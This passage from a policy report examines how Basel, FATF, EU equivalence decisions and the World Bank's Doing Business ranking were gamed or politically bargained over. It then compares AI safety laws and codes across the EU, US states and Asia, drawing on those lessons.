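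FATF found a gap between countries' laws on company ownership and their use of those laws, which fits this pattern. Mock compliance may not fully explain the gap, since a government may intend to enforce a law but lack the staff. Poor countries on the grey list are especially likely to be in that position. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argued that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance while imposing real economic costs.

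Véron made the best case for grading countries on their written rules. He granted that good rules do not make banks safe, but argued that a country with compliant rules can much more easily enforce the standard properly. An honest supervisor who takes office after a scandal can use a law that has gone unenforced for years. Illinois's requirement for yearly audits of AI developers would have some of this value even if its officials did little with the first few reports.

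### Figures improved for the reporting date

Firms can game a rule without their government's help. For example, a bank can make its figures look better on the day it has to report them, which bankers call window dressing.

The Basel Committee requires the banks that matter most to the world financial system to hold extra capital, and a bank's score for size, complexity and links with other banks determines how much. A score from 130 to 229 means extra capital equal to 1 percent of risk-weighted assets, and a score from 230 to 329 means 1.5 percent. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets might score 240 for most of the year, let short-term trades run off in December to score 225 on the last day of the year, and rebuild the trades in January. It would then need $5 billion less capital, even though it posed the same danger to other banks as before for eleven months of the year.

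Banks have an incentive to window-dress because the penalty depends on figures from one known date and jumps at a threshold. In a 2024 consultation, the Basel Committee proposed calculating most of the score from averages over the year instead. On 16 October 2026 it published final amendments to address window dressing in this framework (Basel Committee, 2026), so it considered the problem serious enough to rewrite a rule in use for more than a decade.

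The problem can also affect the country reviews, because a lenient rule will seem to have very little effect if the sampled banks shrink the relevant business before each reporting date. The older Basel standard on trading risks already required regulators to ensure that banks do not show much lower risks on reporting dates. China's rules lacked this requirement until the regulator added it, along with other changes, on the last day of the review.

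AI developers will have similar opportunities. A developer that is audited once a year might fill its vacant safety posts and catch up on its records the month before the visit. The revenue threshold in the state laws is harder to manipulate this way because it is based on a full year's revenue.

### International standards as a pretext

A government can also go beyond what a standard requires for its own reasons. FATF has long told countries to protect non-profit organisations from abuse by people who finance terrorism, which gives governments a respectable reason to control their critics' money.

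In December 2020, a year after FATF published a critical review of Türkiye, the Turkish parliament passed a law that its sponsors presented as a measure against the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also widened official inspections of associations and let the interior minister suspend staff and board members charged with terrorism offences. Prosecutors had brought such charges against many activists and journalists. Human rights groups objected that these provisions went far beyond anything FATF required. In October 2021 FATF put Türkiye on the grey list anyway, and told it to supervise non-profits without discouraging legitimate work.

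FATF began to study such side effects in 2021, and in 2023 it revised its recommendation on non-profits to stress that measures must be focused and proportionate. The revision makes the pretext harder to use, but it does not undo laws that governments have already passed, and governments can still tell the public that foreigners demanded those laws.

Basel's method would miss this kind of abuse because rules stricter than the standard do not affect the grade. That does little harm when the stricter rule requires banks to hold more capital. But a government could pass an AI law in the name of safety that gave the police access to users' conversations or let officials block a model because its answers criticised them, and a reviewer who checked only for gaps would not flag it.

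### Whether the corrections lasted

Defenders of peer review have a strong reply to complaints about last-minute changes, which is that reviews are meant to change the rules. A government that fixes 90 problems to get a better grade has still fixed them, and banks must follow the new rules whatever its motive. If corrections made during a review did not count toward the grade, governments would have less reason to make them. Officials can also use the review deadline to move a dull technical amendment ahead of other business.

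The reply holds only if the corrections last, and there is little evidence about whether they do. From 2015 to 2019, governments reported each year on what they had done about the problems that remained after their reviews, but the Basel Committee (2017) stated that it had neither reviewed nor evaluated the actions they reported. In its last such announcement, the Basel Committee (2019) described actions that members had "taken or planned", so some may not have been carried out. It said that more reports would follow, but its list shows none after March 2019. The pandemic may be the reason, since the Committee postponed its outstanding country reviews in March 2020.

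Outside assessors have returned to check far less often. Each of the 19 jurisdictions had one review of its capital rules and one of its liquidity coverage rules between 2012 and 2017. The Basel Committee lists only two published follow-up assessments from those 38 reviews. Japan's, in 2016, found that the authorities had addressed some of the problems from 2012.

In 2015 assessors graded Mexico's liquidity rules "compliant" overall and on every component, but left three issues for later teams, according to a later Basel Committee account. In December 2023, eight years after the first grade, the Committee lowered it to "largely compliant". A lower grade can mean that a country has loosened its rules, or that a gap the first team tolerated has come to matter more.

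Two cases are too few to generalise from, and the way assessors choose what to re-examine makes it harder to find more. The list for later teams includes only problems that were still open when the review ended. If a government corrected a problem before the cut-off date, nobody has a specific duty to check whether the correction is still in force. It is now too late to check many of these corrections, because the Committee has since replaced much of the text that assessors used in the first round, and the reviews due by 2030 will compare national rules with the new version.

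On this evidence, the Basel reviews clearly got governments to change their rules quickly, but it is mostly unknown whether the changes lasted. A later review team could find out with little effort by asking for the current text of each correction listed in the previous review's annex.

### Countermeasures and their limits

Averages work against window dressing because a bank would have to actually shrink its business for the whole year to look smaller. But averaging requires something that firms can measure every day. A reviewer could average the time AI companies take to report incidents, but not the quality of their safety frameworks. It may be better to ask a developer for its records from a randomly chosen past date, which it could not have known to prepare for.

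Tests of whether a rule is binding make last-minute corrections harder. When assessors reviewed China's notices in 2013, they did not yet apply the current test of permanence, and the regulator only said that it intended to move the notices into its main capital rules in 2014 or 2015. Even the current test relies on predicting whether a rule will last, and a government that means to withdraw a rule will not tell the assessors.

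Repeat visits are a way to check the prediction. The European Banking Authority (EBA) is stricter about this than the Basel Committee. The EBA says it must report, two years after a peer review, on whether supervisors' responses were adequate and effective. FATF's shorter cycle of reviews should have a similar effect. But governments know the dates well in advance. The Basel Committee publishes its timetable years ahead, so a finance ministry can plan when to make corrections and when to bring back exemptions.

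Effectiveness grades are the main defence against mock compliance, since an unused law produces no cases to show the assessors. But countries can game them. Police who expect a visit can bring a batch of easy prosecutions, and a ministry that keeps good records will look better than one that does the same work but keeps poor ones. Harassing charities would also raise the number of inspections and prosecutions. FATF's assessors can catch some of this in private meetings with firms, and would catch more if they always met the organisations that a law restricts too.

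## How political bargaining changes grades and equivalence decisions

Besides changing its rules or its records, a government can pressure the people who judge them. It can attack the method, argue for a higher grade, or tie the decision to something else under negotiation. The EU fought two Basel reviews of its bank capital rules, and it has used its own equivalence decisions to pressure Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

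### The grades on the draft law

In 2012 the EU was still negotiating the law that would bring in Basel III, so assessors graded a draft. The Basel Committee's *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment (Level 2)* (2012) lists the assessors as Charles Littrell, an Australian supervisor, and five officials from Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. They gave 12 of the 14 components one of the top two grades and the other two the third grade, which was then called "materially non-compliant". They gave no overall grade because the rules were not final.

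One of the two low grades was for the definition of capital. The Basel standard calls for the core of a bank's capital to consist of common shares, which the bank never has to repay. The draft did not require common shares, and it let cooperative banks count shares that their members could cash in. A cooperative in trouble would have to pay members when it needed the money itself, or refuse, which would alarm everyone else.

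The other was for banks' own risk models. The draft let banks that used models keep some of their assets on the standard formulas permanently, and most of those assets got a risk weight of zero. In the countries that applied the exemption broadly, 16 banks had left government debt averaging 5.49 percent of their total exposures outside their models. For one bank, the figure was about 20 percent.

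The assessors had little evidence on the size of these gaps. They asked 33 banks for figures and got nearly complete data from 13. Ten of those overstated their core capital ratio by up to half a percentage point, and three by more than one point. The assessors therefore relied mainly on their own judgment.

Michel Barnier, the EU's commissioner for financial services, objected that same day, saying the two low grades lacked "rigorous evidence and a well-defined methodology". The European Commission's *Commissioner Michel Barnier's Reaction To The Basel Committee's Preliminary "Regulatory Consistency Assessment"* (2012) also complained that nobody had said how large an effect must be to count as material, and that assessors treated the three jurisdictions under review differently. In one of the other two, evidently the United States, banks still used the rules of the first Basel accord, which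 their supervisors estimated lowered capital requirements by about 20 percent. Assessors had graded that country's rules on models "largely compliant", while the EU got a worse grade for an issue involving 5 percent of exposures.

The complaint about missing thresholds was fair, and the Committee still has not set any. The comparison with the United States is weaker, because assessors were grading the content of the new rules each side had drafted, and the Committee tracked separately whether banks were already using them. The average of 5 percent was also misleading, because one bank was at 20 percent.

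### The grades on the final law

The Basel Committee's *Implementation of capital standards* described the period before the drafts became final as a "window of opportunity" for closing the gaps. In 2012, the EU's component on counterparty risk in derivatives was graded "largely compliant". Late in the negotiations, however, EU lawmakers created a bigger gap by exempting many derivatives from a capital charge, and in December 2014 the component received the lowest possible grade.

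| Grade | EU draft, 2012 | EU final rules, 2014 | US final rules, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 7 components | 8 components | 7 components |
| Largely compliant | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | None given | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The exemption concerns losses that a bank can suffer without anyone missing a payment. Suppose an airline is likely to owe a bank €10 million on an interest-rate contract. If market prices imply a 2 percent chance that the airline will default, and the bank would lose 60 percent of the money if it did, the contract is worth €120,000 less than its face value. If the chance of default rises to 10 percent, the deduction grows to €600,000, and the bank has lost €480,000 even though the airline is still paying. Accountants call this deduction a credit valuation adjustment,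 or CVA. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against increases in CVA because such losses hurt many banks in the 2008 crisis.

EU law exempted contracts with most non-financial companies, governments and pension funds from the capital requirement for CVA risk. Three months after the grade, the EU's own banking authority reported that 26 banks held €12.4 billion against this risk and would have needed €31.1 billion without the exemptions (EBA, 2015). Core capital ratios would have fallen by more than 0.2 percentage points at 18 of the banks, by more than 0.5 points at ten of those, and by more than 3 points at one. The 26 were mostly large banks that traded a lot of derivatives, so the effect on an ordinary European bank would be smaller.

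The EBA was also unconvinced by the scope of the exemption. It covers companies that do not have to send their trades through a clearing house, and these companies often post no collateral. A bank is most exposed to a decline in a customer's credit when it holds no collateral, so lawmakers waived the charge where that risk was highest.

EU lawmakers had also reduced the capital banks needed for loans to small businesses. Basel III raised the capital a bank needs, including a new buffer, from 8 to 10.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. The EU offset this increase for small-business loans by multiplying their risk weight by 0.7619, which is 8 divided by 10.5. A €1 million loan with a risk weight of 100 percent would have needed €105,000 of capital under Basel III, but in the EU it still needed €80,000. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded*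 (2014) lists the treatment of small businesses, companies and governments as the reason for the third grade on banks' models.

The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) defended the small-business discount as a deliberate choice that elected lawmakers made to keep credit flowing. It added that the Basel Committee was about to rewrite the CVA charge anyway, and that all 20 banks in the sample held far more capital than the minimum even after correcting for the deviations. Those capital levels are reassuring about the banks, but they don't resolve the review's findings about the rules. The Commission also argued that the EU needs some flexibility because it applies one rulebook to 8,000 banks of every size. Véron replied in his Bruegel article that lawmakers could have kept the contentious provisions for smaller banks,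 which the Basel standards do not cover.

Eight leading members of the European Parliament went further on the morning the grades came out. They called the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency" and said that its opinion could not change democratic decisions, according to the EPP Group's *Senior MEPs rebuff criticism by Basel Committee* (2014). The charge of secrecy was wrong, at least about the review, because the report named the assessors and the sampled banks and printed the EU's reply. The complaint about legitimacy was partly right. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, as the Basel Committee (2025) states, and the lawmakers were free to ignore the grade. But the EU and its largest members had endorsed Basel III at G20 summits, so the Committee was holding them to a standard they had accepted.

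### Did anyone bargain over the grades?

The EU's grade for its definition of capital rose from "materially non-compliant" in 2012 to "largely compliant" in 2014, although the final law kept the disputed provisions on insurance subsidiaries and cooperative banks. Véron concluded that EU negotiators had convinced the assessors that these provisions mattered less than they had first thought.

Persuasion of this kind need not be improper. The 2012 assessors had little data and no final text, and they expected some of their findings to stop applying as the law progressed. A second team with figures from 20 banks could honestly reach a milder view. The grade alone doesn't show whether the EU changed the assessors' minds with data or with pressure, so an outsider has to check the calculations. Regardless of what happened on this component, the EU still received the lowest grade for derivatives.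 Its overall grade was "materially non-compliant", the best that today's one-notch guidance would normally allow with that derivatives grade.

Mark Branson, the head of the Swiss supervisor, led the review of the United States. Five of his seven team members came from EU bodies: the European Commission and authorities in Germany, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom, then still an EU member (Basel Committee, *Assessment of Basel III regulations*, 2014). They were grading American rules while other officials graded the EU's, and the two reports came out on the same day. They had a motive to be harsh, so that the EU would look better by comparison, but also to be lenient, in the hope that the favour would be returned.

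Their report does not clearly support either view. They were strict with an American rule on trading risks, giving it the third grade although it raised capital ratios by only 0.06 percentage points on average and 0.235 at most. For most of the banks that the EBA studied, the EU's derivatives exemption would have had about as large an effect as the American rule had on the worst-affected American bank, or a larger one. The two figures cover one deviation each and come from different samples, but they suggest that the EU deserved its lower overall grade. *Europe barely passes global bank rules test* (Jones, 2014) reported the Committee's explanation that the American deviations had a limited effect on stability and gave American banks no big competitive advantage.

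The United States received credit for a proposed rule when the Basel Committee assessed its rules on banks' internal models. Those rules lacked many of Basel's minimum requirements. On 18 November 2014, after the assessors had finished their main work, American agencies proposed a rule that covered 22 of the missing paragraphs. The Committee extended the cut-off date to the end of November so that the proposal could count, although it was not expected to become final until the following spring. The assessors wrote that the component would otherwise have received "a more conservative result". Under today's Handbook, a draft like this would not receive credit.

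The assessors also accepted assurances about supervision. Basel requires a bank to keep documented criteria for assigning its operational losses, such as those from fraud, to its different businesses. American rules did not require this, but the agencies said that their examiners looked at how banks did it, and the assessors judged the gap unlikely to matter. The Commission had complained in 2012 that assessors trusted supervisors elsewhere to fill gaps in the rules but did not trust European ones, so it is odd that a mostly European team then trusted American supervisors in the same way.

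The assessors had a conflict of interest, which the Committee could have avoided by choosing assessors from places that were not awaiting their own grades. This evidence does not show that anyone traded one grade for another.

### What the EU changed afterwards

The grade did not persuade EU lawmakers to repeal the derivatives exemption. In March 2015 the EBA (2015) said the exemptions should be "reconsidered or removed", but only after the Basel Committee had finished revising the charge. It also told supervisors not to use their power over individual banks to restore the missing requirement in full, because that would overrule the legislature. The EBA recommended removal again when it advised on the last part of Basel III, according to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Advice on EU Implementation of Basel III*.

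The EU law that took effect in January 2025 introduced most of that last part but kept the exemption. Banks must now tell their supervisors how much capital they would need without it, so supervisors can at least see the gap. In 2020, the EU also extended the small-business discount to larger loans.

Part of the gap closed because the Basel Committee changed its standard. The December 2017 revision gave many loans to smaller companies a lower risk weight of 85 percent, and it let banks use models for some classes of assets and standard formulas for others. It is hard to establish whether European pressure produced these changes. Even so, a jurisdiction with a seat on the committee can reduce its deviation by helping to change the standard instead of its own law.

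### Swiss stock exchanges

The Commission may weigh external policy as well as the rules when it decides on equivalence, and with Switzerland it did so openly.

Since January 2018, EU law has required investment firms to trade shares on EU exchanges or on foreign ones that the Commission considers equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission found that Swiss exchanges met the legal conditions, but it recognized them for only one year. That same month it recognized exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia with no end date. The Swiss decision said an extension would depend partly on progress toward a treaty on the EU's overall relationship with Switzerland. The treaty covered subjects such as the free movement of workers and had little to do with share trading.

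The Commission extended its recognition of Swiss exchanges once, by six months. The Swiss government still had not signed the treaty, and the recognition lapsed on 30 June 2019. The exchanges kept the same rules and supervisor after it lapsed.

Switzerland responded with a countermeasure it had prepared, barring EU exchanges from trading the shares of Swiss companies. Because the EU's requirement applied only to shares that also traded in the EU, European firms could then legally buy Swiss shares in Zurich, and trading moved there. The Commission's pressure therefore did Switzerland little harm, and in May 2021 the Swiss government abandoned the treaty talks. In 2024 the EU narrowed its trading requirement so that it no longer covered most Swiss shares, which resolved the dispute without a new equivalence decision.

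### London clearing houses after Brexit

The United Kingdom's exit from the EU's single market at the end of 2020 came close to an experiment, because its financial law was then almost entirely a copy of EU law. A reviewer comparing only the rules should have found them equivalent in every field.

The Commission recognised British clearing houses for 18 months but did not recognise British stock exchanges at all, and trading in EU companies' shares left London for Amsterdam and other EU cities within days. The rules did not account for the different treatment. EU banks could easily trade shares elsewhere, but a London clearing house handled most interest-rate contracts in euros, and cutting EU banks off from it would have endangered the EU's own financial system.

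The Commission has since extended the clearing decision twice, first to June 2025 and then to June 2028. The time limits are defensible because British authorities would decide how a clearing house that holds European banks' money should behave in a crisis, and Britain may also change its rules. But the Commission has also used the time to pull business into the EU. A law adopted in 2024 requires many large users to keep active accounts at EU clearing houses. Each extension depends on how much the EU still relies on London as well as on whether British rules are good enough.

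Europe depends on American AI models in much the same way. If the EU gave the Commission power to recognise foreign AI laws, the Commission would find it much harder to refuse a country whose models European companies could not do without than one whose models they hardly used.

### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The politics were mostly public in the Swiss and British cases, but World Bank officials secretly altered the data behind a published ranking.

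From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly report that eventually ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared about their rank, and some passed reforms mainly to improve it. Bank staff collected answers from local lawyers and accountants, turned them into scores and combined the scores into one rank for each economy.

The report published in October 2017 had ranked China 85th in draft, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China's support mattered. According to the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank's board later hired to investigate, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the team to find a way to improve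 China's position. The team changed some of the answers on starting a business, borrowing and paying taxes, and China came out 78th again. Georgieva rejected the findings about her. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, reviewed them in October 2021 and kept her, saying that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

The investigators also found changes in the 2020 report. Jordan was due to top the list of most improved economies until staff, on their superiors' instructions, raised the score of Saudi Arabia, a large customer for the Bank's paid advice. Azerbaijan was ranked 34th when it should have been 28th.

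Outsiders did not catch any of this. Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, almost three years after the China report. The Bank paused the series, audited the data, published corrected ranks and, in September 2021, ended the ranking. The investigators also reported that team members feared retaliation if they objected, which probably explains part of the delay.

The design made tampering easy. A few altered answers moved a country by seven places, and no assessor signed the result. The Bank's managers depended on funding from the governments they ranked and had access to the people who held the data. The successor report, *Business Ready*, gives scores but no overall ranking, which makes any single change less valuable.

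### What the safeguards caught

Publishing names, reasons and replies let anyone see that the American team included assessors with conflicts of interest, though it did not keep them off the team. Readers can also find the late extension of the cut-off date in a footnote and work out how much difference it made. Nobody could check China's rank in this way because the Bank did not publish the original answers.

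The Basel Committee added a separate review team after its first reports in 2012. This makes grades harder to shift, because someone who wanted to change one would now have to convince two groups from different countries. The pressure on the World Bank team came from the people above it, so another layer of management approval would not have helped. Staff who spoke up and an outside investigator who reported to the board did help.

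Time limits did worse. The Swiss decision lapsed without any finding that Swiss rules had weakened. Courts have annulled adequacy decisions that the Commission should not have made, but they offered no remedy here because the Commission had only let a decision expire. A law could remove this source of leverage by keeping recognition in force until the Commission publishes a finding that the foreign rules have fallen short.

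### The strain on Basel in 2026

These safeguards protect the comparison with a standard, but they are less useful when governments stop treating the standard as binding. The final part of Basel III was due in January 2023. By the end of September 2026, 47 percent of member jurisdictions had brought all of it into force, according to the Basel Committee. About 85 percent applied the new rules on credit risk, but just over 40 percent applied those on trading risks, where the largest international banks compete most directly.

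The big jurisdictions are waiting for one another on Basel III. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), a summary of a March 2026 panel, reports that the EU has postponed its trading rules twice, to 2027, and that the Commission is prepared to act if the American version puts European banks at a disadvantage. The United Kingdom published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from January 2027, two years late. It is letting banks keep their existing trading models until 2028, in case it wants to align with the United States. American agencies published a new proposal this year, but it contains no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

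In 2014 the American agencies promised to consider fixing their trading-risk rule as quickly as possible once the Basel Committee finished revising the standard, which it did in 2019.

Speakers at the Eurofi panel disagreed about who is to blame for the divergence. A regulator attributed much of it to lobbying by large international banks and doubted the industry's claim that EU requirements are tougher than American ones. An industry speaker pointed out that core capital ratios average about 16 percent at EU banks, compared with 13 percent in the United States. Those figures don't show which requirements are tougher, because the two sides calculate risk-weighted assets differently, which is why a common standard is needed. A politician on the panel said that the Basel Committee's latest implementation report confirmed that the EU was compliant. If that meant the Committee's regular progress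 report, the claim was too strong, because that report covers only timing and assessors have not yet graded the content of the EU's new rules.

They are due to do so in the same quarter of 2029 as the American review, so EU officials could again grade American rules while waiting for their own result.

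## Choosing the standard for comparing AI safety laws

Basel assessors look for differences between a country's rules and the Basel text. The Basel Committee's members agreed on that text, promised to write it into their own law and let foreign officials grade the result. The United States, China and the EU have not done this for any text on AI safety, so an assessor of AI laws would have no such text to compare them with.

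The only binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, does not fill the gap. It opened for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) found that the treaty covers AI systems in general and does not mention loss of control over advanced systems or their use in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A country could comply fully with the treaty without imposing any duties on the companies that train the most capable models.

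### Texts that could serve as the standard

The most detailed candidate is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's extra duties for the most advanced models are short and broad: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The chapter breaks these duties into specific steps. A company must write a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when its models will go beyond the highest tier they have reached. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days and review the framework at least every 12 months. It must also carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. An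 assessor could look for each of these steps in another country's law.

The Code leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, to each company, which must set and justify its own criteria. Two developers could therefore accept very different levels of risk and both follow the Code.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways.

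Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about whether the Code will spread beyond Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argued that companies will follow the Code's safety measures everywhere, because the measures apply to the model itself and building a different model for each market costs too much. Christoph (2026) replied, in effect, that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Both can be right, because a safeguard that a company trains into a model goes wherever the model goes, but the company need not send California the unredacted framework it sends the EU. Existing AI safety laws mostly require paperwork, so Christoph's point matters more to someone comparing laws.

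The G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. It has wider political support than the EU Code, since the United States and Japan both endorsed it, and sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied belong to a group of countries supporting the Hiroshima process. But its guidance to companies, to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, is so general that almost any law that mentions testing would satisfy it, and every country would get the top grade.

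Companies made a firmer promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to hold back any model whose severe risks it could not keep below its own limits. None of the American state laws requires companies to hold back such models. New York's legislature passed a similar ban, but the final law does not include it.

Companies' record on the commitments since then is mixed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, which had signed the commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its ability to find software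 vulnerabilities. This was consistent with the pledge, but CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled it. Governments also lost interest, and the later summits in Paris and India had "Action" and "Impact" in their names instead of "Safety". The commitments apply to companies, so a government would have to write them into law before an assessor could grade that government on them.

An advantage of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, is that American, Chinese and European experts already draft them together. Their main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. The certificate covers the company's procedures and gives little information about what its models can do.

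*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that such standards are limited because a model may behave differently on inputs that nobody tested. It proposes that each AI system carry a machine-readable label with comparable figures on bias, energy use and the origin of its training data. These labels would make systems easier to compare across borders. They would not help with severe risks, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might have the same label as one that could not.

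Lawmakers have left room for international standards. California requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate them, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Under the EU Code, signatories may be able to rely on them. The AI Act gives the most weight to standards that the EU has officially published, since a company that follows one is presumed to comply. Schwab and colleagues found that no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

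A last possibility is to base the standard on what existing laws have in common. CSIS compared nine texts and found four measures in all of them: developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Governments have already accepted these measures, so this is the easiest standard to agree on.

The nine texts that agree come from a narrow range of sources. Six are American state laws or bills, one is a proposal by Anthropic, and none is a law or bill from an Asian country. Some of the same people also worked on several of them. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code. This overlap makes the agreement weaker evidence of a consensus than it would be if the texts had been written independently.

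Reviewers would find no deviations from a standard that contains only what everyone already does. CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator, and cites a rating by the group SaferAI in which the best developer scored 34 percent for its risk management. The shared measures are useful as a list of headings, but the detail would have to come from elsewhere, and the EU Code is the best source for most of it. Governments outside Europe would probably insist on adopting the Code under another name.

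### Would a code or a pledge count as a rule?

Basel assessors apply their seven tests to the documents a country offers as its rules. The Basel text itself would fail several of these tests, so a shared standard for AI does not have to be law. But a country that wants credit for meeting the standard needs rules that pass the tests. Suppose four governments offered the four voluntary texts as part of their regimes.

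| Basel test | EU Code | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a clear legal hierarchy | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless a law refers to it |
| Public and easy to find | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partly, since ISO sells it |
| Companies and regulators regard it as binding | Partly | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A court would uphold it | Doubtful | Fail | Fail | Fail |
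| Ignoring it has the same effect as breaking a law | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Clear language | Partly | Fail | Partly | Pass |
| Likely to remain in force | Partly | Probably | Doubtful | Pass |

The sixth test also asks whether the document matches the standard in substance and spirit, which nobody can judge until there is a standard.

The EU Code does best because the AI Act provides for it. Companies that sign have reason to treat it as binding, since the Commission will judge them by it. But companies can ignore the Code without breaking the law, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Schwab and colleagues report that EU lawmakers have also deleted the Commission's power to give such a code general validity, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect. An assessor could therefore credit the EU with the Act's broad duties, but not with the Code's yearly framework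 reviews or risk tiers.

California's law makes some voluntary promises enforceable by requiring large developers to write, implement and publish their own safety frameworks. Each framework would pass most of the Basel tests until the company rewrote it, which the law allows. An assessor could credit California for making developers keep their published promises, but not for any particular safeguard in them.

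The same trade-off between precision and legal force appears in many countries. Of the 20 binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined, only five define general-purpose AI or something close to it, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. If assessors counted only binding rules, they would be grading the less precise part of most countries' AI policy.

### Comparing the laws by component

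The table applies Basel's component-by-component approach, without the grades, to eight jurisdictions' rules on advanced AI as they stood in the second half of 2026.

| | Safety framework | Model evaluation | Independent audit | Whistleblower protection | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Detailed in the Code | Required by law | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | General EU law, which covers breaches of the AI Act | Up to 3% of global turnover |
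| California | Must publish and follow | Must publish summaries of its own assessments | Must disclose any use of outside evaluators | In the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | As in California | As in California | As in California | None in the Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | As in California | As in California | Yearly from 2028 | In the Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
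| South Korea | Legal duty to manage risks | Legal duty to assess risks, but not to test models | None | General law only | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary | None | General law only | None |
| China | No general duty to publish one | Security assessment of services that could sway public opinion | The regulator reviews filings | No rule specific to AI developers | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
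| UK | Voluntary pledges | A government institute tests models by agreement | None | General law only | None |

Similar requirements can serve different purposes. According to Wasi and colleagues, China requires filings and security assessments for systems that influence public opinion or social order. The American state laws cover catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU rules cover catastrophes and harms to society such as large-scale manipulation. A reviewer who ticked "model evaluation" for all three would be treating a check on political content and a test for weapons knowledge as the same safeguard.

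Audit requirements are unsettled. California's legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York's removed a similar one, according to CSIS. In Europe, the Code tells developers to use independent evaluators, but a developer can go without if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025)). While there are few evaluators to hire, the second exception could exempt most developers. A reviewer would want to know how often companies had used it, which can't be learned from the text of the Code.

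New York looks weakest of the three states on whistleblower protection because its legislators removed that protection from the RAISE Act. Under the Basel Committee's principle of substance over form, New York could still pass if its general employment law protects the same people. The reviewer would have to check whether that law covers an engineer who reports a danger that no law yet forbids.

The penalties differ most. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The Commission can also order a company to recall a model, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

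### Two comparisons from 2026

Schwab and colleagues studied 19 countries or territories, including Australia and the United Arab Emirates, plus the EU. They call these jurisdictions AI middle powers because they matter to how the world uses AI but have no frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's primary legal texts for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded that a provision was absent only after a complete search, to distinguish jurisdictions with no rule from those nobody had examined. Outside experts then checked each jurisdiction's findings.

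The study found 101 relevant instruments. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. South Africa had nothing that met the study's criteria after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April 2026.

In the study's main table, Japan's row has the same letters as the EU's because both address all four subjects through economy-wide rules. Only the colour of the cells distinguishes the EU's binding law from Japan's guidance. Counting provisions would mislead more. Korea has five binding provisions on risk assessment, Brazil has three and the EU has one, but Brazil's apply to courts that use AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. The EU's single provision covers every developer whose model is classed as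 posing systemic risk. Schwab and colleagues warn that their counts measure how much text there is, not how strong it is.

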